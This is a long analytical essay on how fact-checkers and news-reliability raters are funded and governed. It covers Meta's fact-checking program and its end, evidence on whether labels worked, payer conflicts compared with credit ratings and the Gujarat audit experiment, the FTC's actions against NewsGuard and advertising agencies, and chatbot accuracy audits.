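*Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact* (Sanders and Catalanello, 2025) describes the process from the fact-checkers' side. Meta's software flagged possible misinformation using signals such as user feedback and how fast a post was spreading. During major news events, it also searched for keywords. Fact-checkers saw the flagged posts and chose which claims to check by their own editorial standards. They could also find claims themselves. In January 2025, for example, PolitiFact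 checked a Threads post claiming that 22 states would not certify the presidential election.

The fact-checker then did the reporting, published an article and picked a rating from Meta's list. In the program's later years the options were False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire and True. PolitiFact's staff had to translate ratings from their own six-step scale into these categories.

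Meta decided what happened to a post in each category. It added a warning label with a link to the fact-check and notified people who had shared the post. Meta could also show posts rated False, Altered or Partly False to fewer people, stop recommending them and refuse to run them as advertisements, according to *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion from the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation. Software then attached the same fact-check to similar posts, so a single rating could affect many posts that no fact-checker had read. Facebook told partners in 2017 that a False rating cut a post's later views by about 80 percent on average. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, notes that the company never disclosed exactly how the reduction worked.

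Meta exempted opinions and anything politicians said themselves from fact-checking. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, argued in 2019 that a private company should not referee political debates or keep politicians' words from their audience. That is a reasonable worry about a company with billions of users, but the exemption also spared Meta from penalising the people who could regulate it. PolitiFact kept checking politicians on its own website, where its verdicts had no effect on what Facebook users saw.

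A user who disagreed with a rating could appeal to the fact-checker that had issued it, or correct the post and ask for the rating to be removed. This process could achieve little, as The BMJ, a medical journal, found in late 2021. Lead Stories, one of Meta's American partners, rated the journal's investigation of a contractor in Pfizer's vaccine trial as Missing Context. The journal's editors complained in an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, but Lead Stories stood by its rating and Meta didn't overrule it.

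### What Meta paid and who depended on it

Meta has said that it spent more than $100 million on fact-checking between 2016 and 2022, but it has not published what each partner received. Full Fact, a British charity, disclosed that it received $171,800 for the first half of 2019 and published 96 fact-checks under the program in that time, or about $1,800 per fact-check. The payment depended on how much checking Full Fact did. Paying by volume makes obvious hoaxes more attractive to check than difficult half-truths. If a hoax takes one day to check and a half-truth takes five, checking hoaxes earns five times as much per day.

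Many fact-checkers came to rely on Meta's money. The Duke Reporters' Lab *2025 census* counted nearly 160 projects in Meta's program early that year, about a third of the world's active fact-checking projects. Natália Leal, who runs the Brazilian fact-checker Lupa, said some groups had started specifically to work with Meta. PolitiFact's editor called Meta one of PolitiFact's largest sources of revenue.

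The network's 2026 survey reports that the average share of revenue from Meta fell from 45.5 percent in 2024 to 34.3 percent in 2025. The 2025 averages for all sources of income add up to about 128 percent, so they can't all cover the same group of organisations. The survey's breakdown for 85 organisations in the program is more informative. Among them, 37.7 percent got more than half their revenue from Meta, and 21.2 percent got more than three-quarters.

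A fact-checker in that position has a reason not to annoy Meta, but there's little sign that fact-checkers went easy on the company. In the same survey, 78.1 percent named Meta's platforms among the most common sources of the falsehoods they dealt with, ahead of X at 59.9 percent. This is weak evidence of independence, since Meta was paying many of them to look for falsehoods on its platforms. A better test, which no one seems to have published, would compare how often Meta-funded and other fact-checkers examine claims that could embarrass Meta.

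### Who approved the fact-checkers

Meta chose its fact-checking partners from organisations accredited by the International Fact-Checking Network or, in Europe, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN). Fact-checkers founded the European network in 2022, and it has its own code. The international network's code requires fact-checkers to disclose their methods, funding, ownership and corrections policy, and to document their sources well enough for others to replicate the findings. It also forbids them to focus unduly on one political side. Outside assessors check each applicant's work against the code.

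Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact and co-founded the international network, answered the charge of bias by pointing to this code, according to OPB's *Meta says it will end fact checking* (2025). He said Zuckerberg knew that participants had signed up to transparency and nonpartisanship. But signing a code doesn't show that a fact-checker is following it. An assessor who reads a sample of published checks can notice missing sources quite easily, but a slant in the choice of claims is much harder to notice because the assessor would need to know which claims the organisation passed over.

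The accreditor has conflicts of interest too. The Poynter Institute runs the network and also owns PolitiFact, which the network accredits. The network gives out grants and other help, and 53.3 percent of the organisations that answered its survey had received some in 2025. If the network refused to renew an organisation's accreditation, the organisation could lose its contract with Meta and possibly most of its income. Outside assessors help, but anyone would find it hard to make a decision that could close a small newsroom.

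### The quarrel over bias

Conservative commentators called Facebook's fact-checking partners left-leaning as soon as the company announced the program. In September 2018, the Weekly Standard, a conservative magazine and Facebook partner, rated an article by the liberal site ThinkProgress as false because of its headline about Brett Kavanaugh and abortion. ThinkProgress objected that a political opponent had been able to cut its readership. Facebook later added Check Your Fact, which belongs to the conservative Daily Caller, as a partner.

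Most later complaints came from conservatives, and some were about fact-checkers' mistakes. In 2021, PolitiFact withdrew a "Pants on Fire" verdict on the claim that the coronavirus was man-made, because the virus's origin had turned out to be less settled than the verdict implied. Other complaints were about Facebook's own decisions. In October 2020, the company reduced the reach of a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop while it waited for a fact-check that never came. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that it should not have done so.

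Facebook also made exceptions to its rules in the other direction. NBC News reported in August 2020 that staff had spared Breitbart and other conservative pages the usual penalties for misinformation, partly because they feared people would accuse the company of bias. The fact-checkers had no say in these decisions either.

On January 7, 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end the program in the United States. He said fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had "destroyed more trust than they have created". He also argued that complex moderation systems make mistakes, and that wrongly censoring even 1 percent of posts would affect millions of people. Joel Kaplan, his head of global affairs, wrote that the bias showed in what fact-checkers chose to check, and that too much ordinary political argument had ended up with intrusive labels and reduced reach.

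Neither man offered data, as Sanders (2025) complained in *Meta breaks up with fact-checkers. Here’s how it affects PolitiFact*. Fact-checkers replied that they had never been able to remove a post and that Meta had designed the penalties. "Meta always held the cards," said Neil Brown, the president of Poynter.

Brown is right about who had the power, but fact-checkers share some responsibility for the result, because someone who chose False instead of Missing Context knew that Meta would probably show the post to fewer people. Kaplan's complaint is weaker, because the reduced reach he objected to was Meta's own policy. Meta could have dropped the penalties and kept the fact-checks as plain labels, but it ended both. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* confirmed that the company had also stopped demoting posts as misinformation.

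Kaplan's point about selection is harder to dismiss. Without a full list of false claims to compare the fact-checkers' choices with, neither they nor Kaplan can show whether those choices were fair. Meta had the best data for studying this. It knew which posts its software had flagged, which of them fact-checkers had rated, and how users with different politics had responded. It could have published an analysis before ending the program.

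Politics may also explain the timing. Donald Trump, who had threatened to send Zuckerberg to prison, was about to take office. When a reporter asked whether Zuckerberg was responding to those threats, Trump said, "Probably, yeah." Michael McConnell, a co-chair of the Oversight Board, told NPR that it "certainly looks like this is buckling to political pressure", though he was speaking for himself.

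The fact-checkers had no warning. Lead Stories had signed its 2025 contract two weeks earlier. Fox News' *Meta fact-checkers set to lose revenue, may shut down after Zuckerberg’s pivot* quoted the managing editor of Check Your Fact as saying "we are done in a few months". On April 4, Kaplan announced that the American program would end on April 7, according to Primicias' *Meta anuncia el fin de su programa de verificación de datos* (2025). Notes written by users gradually replaced it.

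Accreditation and editorial freedom protected the fact-checkers' verdicts reasonably well, but neither protected the fact-checkers themselves when Meta's interests changed. Future partners will know this, and an organisation that expects a platform to drop it after a political controversy may avoid checking the claims most likely to cause one, even if nobody at the platform asks it to.

### Did the labels work?

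Fact-checks reduce the sharing of false statements, at least in experiments. *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts* (Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev, 2022) describes an experiment in which French Facebook users saw false statements by a far-right party during the 2019 European election campaign. A random subgroup also saw fact-checks, and another could choose whether to see them. Participants could then share the statements on their own pages. The fact-checks cut sharing by about 45 percent in both subgroups. Each extra click required to share also reduced sharing substantially, so warnings may work partly by slowing people down.

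Labels also seem to work on people who distrust fact-checkers. Sanders and Catalanello cite a 2024 study in Nature Human Behaviour in which warning labels reduced such people's belief in false news by nearly 13 percent and their sharing of it by nearly 17 percent. In a survey Meta published in 2021, 63 percent of people who had seen its warning screens thought it applied them fairly. This is evidence against Zuckerberg's later claim about trust, although opinion could have changed by 2025 and Meta was promoting the program at the time of the survey.

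Cagé, Gallo and colleagues, in *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*, come closer to testing the program. One member of the team worked as a fact-checker at the French news agency AFP for 18 months from December 2021 and recorded 944 false or doubtful stories that came up at editorial meetings. The researchers compared the spread of stories that AFP checked with that of similar stories it didn't check. Indicator reports that fact-checking reduced the reach of false posts on Facebook, and that users' behaviour may explain part of the reduction. AFP sometimes dropped a story because it couldn't find definitive evidence, so the unchecked stories may have differed from the checked ones in ways that affected how they spread.

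A strong effect on each labelled post can still leave most misinformation untouched. A rough estimate is

cut in total views = share of false posts (by views) that get a rating × share of their views still to come × cut in those later views

Facebook's figure for the last term is 80 percent. If fact-checkers rate 10 percent of false posts and the label arrives after 60 percent of the views, the program prevents 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 3 percent, of all views of false posts. The 10 and 60 percent are guesses, but the example shows why both sides could claim to be right about whether the program worked.

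### The program outside the United States

Meta's program still runs in most of the world. When Meta ended the American part, the International Fact-Checking Network expected a worldwide phase-out by 2026 (*State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2024*, 2025). Indicator confirmed in January 2026 that Meta had instead renewed many of its contracts to the end of the year, often for much less money.

On September 9, 2026, Meta began testing user-written notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. During the test, fact-checking continues as before and users don't see the notes. Meta's *Community Notes* says the company will publish the notes and move away from fact-checkers there once it is confident that the feature works. Meta gave no date for the switch, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). It has announced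 no changes for other countries.

The Oversight Board had advised Meta against introducing Community Notes in repressive countries or those with a history of organised disinformation. Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026) reported that the fact-checking network objected to the inclusion of Nicaragua, Venezuela, Ecuador and El Salvador on Meta's list of countries for the notes. EFCSN (2026) had already urged Meta to keep professional checks alongside the notes. The networks' members stand to lose money, but the Oversight Board, which has no such interest, gave similar advice.

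Regulation has probably helped keep the program running in Europe, where the law requires large platforms to reduce the risks from disinformation. In August 2026, Meta and TikTok agreed under EU pressure to fact-check false claims about the border of the Spanish enclave of Ceuta, where a surge had left nearly 100 people dead, according to *Meta and TikTok agree to fact-check border content after Ceuta tragedy* (Stanciuc, 2026).

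### When donors pay

Grants have overtaken Meta as the fact-checkers' largest source of revenue, with an average share of 46.2 percent in 2025. A foundation usually has no posts of its own for the fact-checker to judge, which removes one conflict of interest. But it also has causes, and a fact-checker with a grant for work on climate change will check more claims about climate change. Even if every verdict is right, the donor has influenced which side's errors get counted. That selection then affects the ratings of any firm that uses those fact-checks.

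Donors can withdraw funding as suddenly as platforms can. Vera Files reported that a Mongolian fact-checker told a webinar she had lost money from both Meta and USAID, the American aid agency, in the same year. In the network's survey, 56.9 percent of organisations relied on one source for at least half their revenue, and 76 percent called their finances vulnerable or in crisis. The *2026 census* by Duke Reporters' Lab counts 437 active projects, down from 464 in 2024. The fall is smaller than many fact-checkers predicted, but the count doesn't show how many of the remaining projects are doing less work.

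AI companies have not filled the funding gap. Only 2.9 percent of the surveyed organisations had a formal agreement with one, while 62.8 percent let AI crawlers copy their websites. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that training a model on fact-checking articles may greatly improve its answers on the same subjects. If so, developers are benefiting from work they mostly don't pay for.

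### When the user of the rating pays

NewsGuard earns its money from those who use its ratings, such as advertisers and AI developers, so a publisher can't buy a better score. But it risks being too harsh, because these customers lose little when it wrongly excludes a good site.

NewsGuard also sells data to AI companies while publishing tests of their chatbots, and poor results help advertise that data. Its audit *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found false claims in 35 percent of ten chatbots' answers about the news, up from 18 percent a year before. The finding may well be accurate, but NewsGuard chose the questions and marked the answers itself.

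The test that NPR published with NewsGuard in August 2026 divided up the work:

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran | NewsGuard |
| Writing the fact-checks that served as the answer key | NewsGuard |
| Writing two questions about each narrative | Both |
| Putting the 30 questions to six chatbots | NewsGuard |
| Collecting search results and AI search summaries | NPR |
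| Marking the answers | NPR |

One question in each pair was neutral, and the other assumed that the false story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR counted an answer as a success only if it opened accurately, analysed the claim or its sources correctly, and reached the right conclusion. It counted all other answers as failures, including muddled ones that contained some useful warnings.

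The chatbots succeeded about three-quarters of the time, and NPR reported in its headline that they "did surprisingly well". NPR also compared them with ordinary search engines, which NewsGuard's earlier audits had not done. In this comparison, it counted a failure only when a tool did not challenge the falsehood at all, or when every relevant link on the first page of results repeated it. The chatbots did better than the search engines, which makes their 25 percent failure rate less alarming for someone who would otherwise have used a search engine.

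Having NPR mark the answers removes one way for a commercial interest to influence the result, but NewsGuard still chose the narratives. It could have picked stories it knew would fool chatbots, and NPR would have had no way to tell. There is no evidence that it did. Wack's separate audits of some of the same systems, using similar claims, found a similar range of failure rates, which counts in NewsGuard's favour. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained helpful context and links.

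The sample was also too small to rank the chatbots with much confidence. With 30 questions, a 75 percent success rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and probably more because the questions came in pairs, each about a single event.

Such tests matter commercially. Google said it had already updated some of the answers, and Microsoft's Bing stopped producing AI summaries for the failed questions NPR had shared with it. A fairer arrangement would have several fact-checkers, who could include NewsGuard, submit false claims, draw the test questions at random from those claims, and leave the marking to people who sell nothing to AI companies.

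### When the rated outlet pays

Outlets that want a certificate from the Journalism Trust Initiative pay for their own audits. Under a standard published in 2019, an outlet publishes its answers to a long questionnaire about its ownership, editorial rules and corrections, and an outside certification company then audits them. Reporters Without Borders, which started the scheme, doesn't do the audits itself. This separation is useful, and so are the public answers, because readers and rivals can check them. But an auditor that fails too many outlets may still lose business to other auditors.

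Credit ratings show how badly it can go when raters are paid by those they rate. A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Until about 1970 the agencies sold their ratings to investors, but photocopiers made it easy to share ratings without paying, much as anyone can now read a fact-check for free. The agencies then began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead.

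Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared ratings from two agencies that began charging issuers at different times. Moody's was already charging issuers in the early 1970s, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. In those years, Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated among bonds on which Standard & Poor's had more to gain, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

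The damage became obvious in the financial crisis of 2008. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83 percent of that year's top-rated mortgage securities. The conflict of interest was only part of the cause, along with poor models and a nationwide fall in house prices. But the agencies knew that banks could take their business to another agency if they didn't like a rating.

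Letting publishers choose among raters inflates scores even when every rater is honest. Suppose the Millbrook Courier deserves a score of 58 and needs 60 for a certificate. Each rater's score is right on average but has a standard deviation of 5 points. A single rater would pass the paper about 34 percent of the time. If the Courier can get scores from three raters and publish only the best, its chance of passing rises to 1 − 0.655³, or about 72 percent.

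Congress tightened supervision of the credit rating agencies in 2010 and required them to disclose more about their methods and to keep sales staff out of rating decisions. The Senate had voted for a stronger measure that would have created a board to assign an agency to each new complex security, so that banks couldn't choose. The final law told regulators to study the idea first, and they never adopted it. Issuers still usually choose and pay the agencies that rate them.

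### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a similar reform. The law there required polluting factories to have yearly environmental audits, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories.

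For these factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated the measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for readings that matched the technicians'. The other factories kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the technicians' measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many auditors had reported figures just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more honest where the factory wasn't choosing and paying them. Factories in the new system also cut their pollution, by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average.

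The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and the repeat measurements. But the improvement shows that the auditors had been able to measure pollution properly all along.

### Applying it to source ratings

Process certification is the closest match, since the outlet pays in both cases and a second auditor can check most of the answers, such as whether a newspaper names its owner. The Journalism Trust Initiative could collect fees from outlets in a common pool, assign auditors at random, and have another auditor repeat some of the audits. If it repeated one audit in ten, an auditor who had been lenient with 20 outlets would face an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one of those audits would be repeated.

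AI developers could use a similar pool to pay for source ratings. Each developer that uses ratings would contribute, and the pool would assign publishers to raters and pay the raters a fixed fee. Raters would have less reason to be harsh to please a nervous customer, because no customer could reward them for it. Developers would still decide how to use the scores, so one could still exclude far too many sites.

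Checking the raters would be harder than in Gujarat, where a technician could put a probe in a chimney. No instrument measures reliability, and a second rater may make the same mistakes as the first. The pool would have to pay specialists to do blind checks of individual stories. These checks cost more than repeating a score, but would be necessary for only some publishers.

A pool with many contributors would also have reduced the harm from Meta's decision in January 2025 to end its US fact-checking program. If ten companies each paid a tenth and had to give two years' notice before leaving, no single company could suddenly take away most of a fact-checker's income. Somebody would still have to run the pool, though. In Gujarat the state's regulator oversaw the pollution audits, but many people who would trust a government to monitor pollution wouldn't want it to choose who rates the news.

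## Independence from government: the state as certifier, funder and opponent

The US government bought data from NewsGuard in 2021 and demanded its internal records in 2025. Republicans in Congress took the purchase as a sign that NewsGuard was helping the government censor Americans. NewsGuard called the 2025 demand an attempt to censor it. Both complaints depend on the idea that a body that judges the press shouldn't answer to the state. Some other governments have issued such judgements themselves.

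### Government money

The Defense Department awarded NewsGuard a $749,387 contract for its catalogue of false claims. The company says the contract concerned disinformation from hostile governments and had nothing to do with its ratings of American news sites. NewsGuard had also won $25,000 in 2020 in a State Department and Pentagon contest for tools to detect false claims about COVID-19.

The Global Disinformation Index, a British non-profit that licenses an exclusion list to advertising companies, received $100,000 from the State Department's Global Engagement Center, whose job was to counter foreign propaganda. The National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress funds, gave it more than $500,000. In December 2022, the Index published a report naming the ten American news sites it considered most likely to spread disinformation. Nearly all were conservative or libertarian, including the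 New York Post, Newsmax, the Daily Wire and Reason. The Index kept its exclusion list confidential, so publishers couldn't check whether they were on it. The Endowment ended its support two months after the report came out.

Critics argued that the government was paying private firms to do what the First Amendment forbids it to do itself. There is no known evidence that officials told the raters whom to mark down, which would be the strongest support for that charge. The money funded work on foreign propaganda, but it also helped pay for analysts and software that the firms use in their domestic business. A Pentagon contract also makes a small firm look established to other buyers.

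A customer can influence a rater without giving orders. Anti-war sites such as Consortium News had more reason than Newsmax to worry about NewsGuard's Pentagon contract, because a rater that sells to the military might hesitate to side with the military's critics. No one appears to have tested this by comparing how NewsGuard's scores for such sites changed after the contract with how its scores for other small sites changed over the same period.

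A rater could avoid the problem by refusing money from any government whose claims its analysts have to assess. It would lose a good deal of business, since governments are natural buyers of data on foreign propaganda. Publishing its contracts in full would lose it less business and would at least let rated sites see what the government had bought.

### The demand for NewsGuard's records

By late 2024, hostile officials were a greater threat to NewsGuard than government money was. Brendan Carr, who now chairs the Federal Communications Commission, accused it in a letter to technology companies of belonging to a "censorship cartel", according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote on X that NewsGuard had led "collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative and independent media. Senator Ted Cruz publicised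 a letter to the AI developer Microsoft, which NewsGuard says put pressure on Microsoft. Microsoft later let its contract with NewsGuard lapse, though it hasn't said that politics was the reason.

On May 20, 2025, four months after Ferguson became chairman, the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Its 31 requests covered the period from January 2018 onward and included how NewsGuard arrived at its ratings, which lists it had supplied, who its customers were and what it had told them. NewsGuard produced 41,183 pages and met FTC staff at least ten times. It said its legal costs had exceeded 28 percent of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation.

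In June 2025, the FTC approved a merger between two large advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, on condition that the merged company made no agreements to steer advertising according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. That condition might not have affected NewsGuard, whose criteria don't mention ideology. Newsmax then filed a 14-page comment demanding that the condition cover NewsGuard, according to R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win*. In September, the FTC expanded its definition of viewpoints to include those about "the veracity of news reporting" and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics".

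Ferguson later pointed out, correctly, that the condition doesn't name NewsGuard, that it applies to every firm offering such services, and that other commenters, including the British broadcaster GB News, had also found the first version too weak. But the new definition closely describes NewsGuard's criteria, and a publisher with a score of 20 had asked for the change.

In January 2026, FTC staff narrowed the demand to five of the original specifications. NewsGuard petitioned the FTC the next day to cancel the rest, and on February 6 it sued the agency in federal court. The FTC rejected the petition in March. Ferguson wrote the decision, although part of NewsGuard's complaint was that he was prejudiced against it. He noted that NewsGuard would face no penalty for refusing unless a court first ordered it to comply. This protection is important, but by then the company had already paid for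 most of the work.

On April 15, the FTC and eight states sued three more advertising groups, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, and settled with all three the same day. All eight states' attorneys general are Republicans, according to State AG Report's *FTC, Republican AGs Settle "Brand Safety" Collusion Case*. The FTC approved the action 1–0 because its other commissioner, Mark Meador, had recused himself. The Press Freedom Tracker dates the withdrawal of the demand to April 16, and the R Street Institute dates it to April 17. The FTC told the court that the settlements had resolved the issues behind the demand. Havas, the last of the large groups, has since settled on similar terms, and the FTC has confirmed that a judge approved that order too.

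### When a shared list becomes collusion

An advertiser may refuse to deal with a publisher for almost any reason. Six agencies that each decide independently to use NewsGuard's ratings don't break antitrust law either, even if a low-rated publisher loses the business of all six. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies when competitors make an agreement that unreasonably restrains trade. The FTC's theory is that the agencies made such an agreement, and it doesn't depend on whether the ratings were biased.

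Without an agreement, agencies would compete over how they protect their clients' brands. A cautious agency might avoid all political news, while a rival might check sites individually and offer to reach more people at a lower price. If all agencies adopt one minimum standard, clients lose that choice, and a publisher that one agency turns down can't turn to another.

According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2026), the six groups accounted for $81 billion of the $155 billion in American media spending in 2023, or 52 percent. The Millbrook Courier, the invented local paper, gets 60 percent of its income from advertising. If the six groups placed 52 percent of that advertising and all of them dropped the paper, it would lose about 31 percent of its income.

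The advertising agencies set up a joint body within their American trade association in April 2018. That September it published a "Brand Safety Floor", a list of types of content that should carry no advertising. The World Federation of Advertisers started the Global Alliance for Responsible Media in 2019. The alliance spread a version of the Floor across the industry and added misinformation as a category in June 2022.

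The agencies' messages are the strongest evidence for the theory. A vice president of the trade association said publicly that "media agencies have to put competition aside" on safety. In 2019, a Publicis executive proposed that agencies alert one another to content "to avoid and blacklist". In early 2022, IPG told its rivals it was using NewsGuard to avoid sites with a failing grade, and Publicis told them NewsGuard was available through its global exclusion list. The leader of the Alliance suggested adding "willfully misleading" content to the definition of misinformation and gave Breitbart's selective use of facts as an example.

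The agencies could argue that common definitions help advertisers know what they are buying, much as common film ratings help parents, and that the Floor described kinds of content but left each agency to decide which sites fell below it. The messages about NewsGuard show rivals exchanging plans, which antitrust lawyers dislike, but they don't show a promise that everyone would use its scores. Because these agencies settled, no trial of their conduct will test these points.

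Courts sometimes protect boycotts as political expression. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court protected Black residents of a Mississippi county who had boycotted white merchants to demand civil rights. In 1990 it refused the same protection to lawyers who stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city paid them more. The agencies fit neither case neatly. They weren't campaigning for their own rights, and they didn't stand to gain directly from a publisher's loss of revenue, but they were businesses coordinating a service they sold in competition with one another.

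The theory would also apply to AI companies. If the main chatbot developers agreed through a trade association to exclude every site rated below 60, they would be making the kind of agreement the FTC alleged. A common fund that paid for source ratings would be safer if it had no say in how they were used and each developer decided separately.

### What the orders forbid

The *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2026) binds WPP's media-buying company for ten years. WPP admitted no wrongdoing. The first prohibition, which closely follows the antitrust theory, bars agreements with other agencies to limit business with a publisher because of its news or political and social commentary.

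The order also bars WPP, even when acting alone, from relying on any list or rating that distinguishes publishers by what the order calls "Covered Bases". These include political viewpoints, views about whether news is true, and adherence to journalistic standards set by a third party. WPP may use such a list when an advertiser expressly tells it to, but may not offer one client's list to another.

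| | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| WPP and a rival agree to avoid sites that publish "misinformation" | No |
| WPP decides alone to avoid sites with low NewsGuard scores | No |
| An advertiser tells WPP to use NewsGuard for its own campaign | Yes |
| WPP offers that advertiser's list to a second client | No |
| WPP avoids fraudulent content | Yes |

The clause on journalistic standards also seems to cover process certificates such as the Journalism Trust Initiative's. Read literally, the order prevents WPP from favouring certified outlets unless a client asks it to.

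The order is hard to reconcile with the complaint, which argued that agencies should compete by developing better brand-safety tools, because an agency under the order can't offer a carefully chosen rating as its default. The FTC can reply that regulators often forbid more than the original offence to stop a company from repeating it by other means. If all the agencies could adopt the same rating "independently", they could recreate the shared list without contacting each other. A narrower order could have dealt with that risk by requiring each agency to document its own reasons for choosing a rater.

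The exception for clients' instructions has some merit, because an advertiser that has to ask for a rating knows it is using one, which isn't always true when an agency applies a list by default. But many advertisers will never ask, so NewsGuard loses a large part of its market even though it remains free to publish.

WPP also agreed that a court may hold it in contempt for violating parts of the order that aren't "clear and unambiguous", as long as they are reasonably specific when read in light of antitrust principles. A cautious company will therefore avoid anything resembling a reliability rating. WPP must also help the FTC defend the order if a third party challenges it. The most likely challenger is NewsGuard, which had no part in the settlement.

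### The First Amendment reply

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to drop it because of its advocacy for gun rights. The Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not use their power over one party to suppress another party's speech, but said the regulator was free to pursue real violations of insurance law. Under that rule, the FTC could punish a conspiracy among agencies but could not use the punishment to cut off a rater whose opinions the FTC's chairman disliked.

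*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Texas and Florida laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent the cases back to the lower courts, but the majority wrote that it isn't the government's job to "un-bias" private expression. NewsGuard relies on that passage. If the reasoning applies to ratings, the FTC couldn't order NewsGuard to raise conservative outlets' scores even if critics proved the scores were unfairly low. The reasoning probably also protects an AI developer's choice of sources, although the Court hasn't ruled on chatbots.

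Neither decision gives competitors a right to collude. Ferguson described the demand to NewsGuard as ordinary antitrust work, one of 17 still outstanding in the same investigation. He argued that the recipients, which included advertising agencies, trade associations and advocacy groups, hadn't all engaged in NewsGuard's kind of speech. This is decent evidence that NewsGuard wasn't the only target, but weaker evidence against political hostility, because another recipient was Media Matters for America, a liberal group that monitors conservative media and was also in a dispute with the administration.

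Media Matters reported that advertisements for major brands were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts on X, and some companies stopped advertising there. After receiving a demand from the FTC, Media Matters sued the agency. In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand, finding that the group would probably be able to show that the FTC wouldn't have issued it without a wish to retaliate (summarised in Chen and Moore, 2025, *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*). An appeals court voted two to one not to suspend her order while the FTC appealed, but stressed that its view was preliminary (MediaPost, *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*). Judge Justin Walker dissented. He thought FTC chair Andrew Ferguson's remarks about censorship were what one should expect from an official explaining his enforcement priorities.

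The appeal judges "tore into" the FTC's lawyer at a hearing on April 13, 2026 (Dreid, 2026, *DC Circ. Digs Into FTC Rationale For Media Matters Probe*). Three days later, the FTC withdrew its demand for Media Matters' documents and asked the court to dismiss its own appeal, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. It dropped its demand for NewsGuard's documents at about the same time, and told the court in that case that the settlements had made them unnecessary. That may be true of both sets of documents, but withdrawing the demands also spared the agency a possible defeat.

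NewsGuard has had less success in court than Media Matters. In April, Judge Dabney Friedrich refused its request for an injunction but left it free to ask again. According to NewsGuard's lawyer, she refused because it hadn't shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard has kept publishing its ratings, which makes it harder to prove that the government deterred it from publishing. Unlike Media Matters, it also couldn't point to a single article that had provoked the FTC.

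NewsGuard appealed immediately. In early October 2026, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington questioned its lawyer about what harm the investigation and the Omnicom settlement had done, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The court has not yet ruled. The demand for documents is gone, so the advertising orders, which remain in force, now matter more.

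### The FTC on accuracy in AI

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. A presidential order from December 2025 had required the FTC to explain how consumer law applies when state laws require changes to "truthful outputs".

Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that the FTC quotes AI companies' marketing to show that they promise the best answer their systems can give. Customers who believe that promise expect accuracy, so the FTC argues that a company that secretly steers its system away from a correct answer is deceiving them, which section 5 of the FTC Act forbids. The FTC adds that complying with a state law is no excuse, and singles out Colorado's AI law, which it regards as partly overridden by federal law.

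Under the FTC's proposed policy, companies could avoid deceptive steering by telling customers how they steer their AI products. The disclosure would have to be repeated, clear and conspicuous, according to Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026). This is the best part of the proposal, because the FTC can require a notice about an exclusion list without deciding which publishers are reliable.

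The rest of the argument does require the FTC to decide what is true. Suppose a chatbot excludes the Courier for scoring 55 and tells a resident that the town budget is balanced, when the Courier alone has correctly reported that the council overspent. To call this deceptive steering, the FTC would need to establish the correct answer and then show that the developer chose the filter for ideological reasons, not in a mistaken attempt to improve accuracy. A budget can be audited, but the FTC's own example is a model trained to correct "historical injustices in the facts", where officials and developers are much more likely to disagree about what the facts are.

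The advertising orders make this position awkward. In those orders, the FTC classes a judgement about the truth of news as a political viewpoint on which an advertising agency may not act. In the AI proposal, it assumes it can recognise accuracy well enough to accuse a company of suppressing it. The FTC could distinguish settled facts from contested ones, but it would then have to decide which facts are settled.

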